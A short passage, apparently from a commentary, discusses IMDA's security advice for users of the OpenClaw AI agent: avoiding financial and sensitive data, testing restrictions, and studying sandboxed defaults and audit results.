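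IMDA advises individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data, and not to install it on a main computer that holds such data. It also recommends testing each restriction by asking the agent to do something it shouldn't be able to do, which takes a minute and needs no expertise. Much of the remaining advice, such as routing all traffic through a central proxy or training staff, suits companies better. A hobbyist who reads the whole document may well decide that none of it is meant for them.

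Guidance like this reaches people who are already worried, so it will probably change less than a new default would. It can still influence developers, who can change the software for everyone.

OpenClaw's maintainers could test which remedies work by giving some new installations a sandboxed default, with the owners' consent, and checking a month later how many owners had kept it and which tasks had failed. Researchers could also ask owners to share the results of `openclaw security audit`, with private details removed, and their reasons for each setting. The answers would distinguish owners who weighed and accepted the risk from those who didn't know they had a choice.
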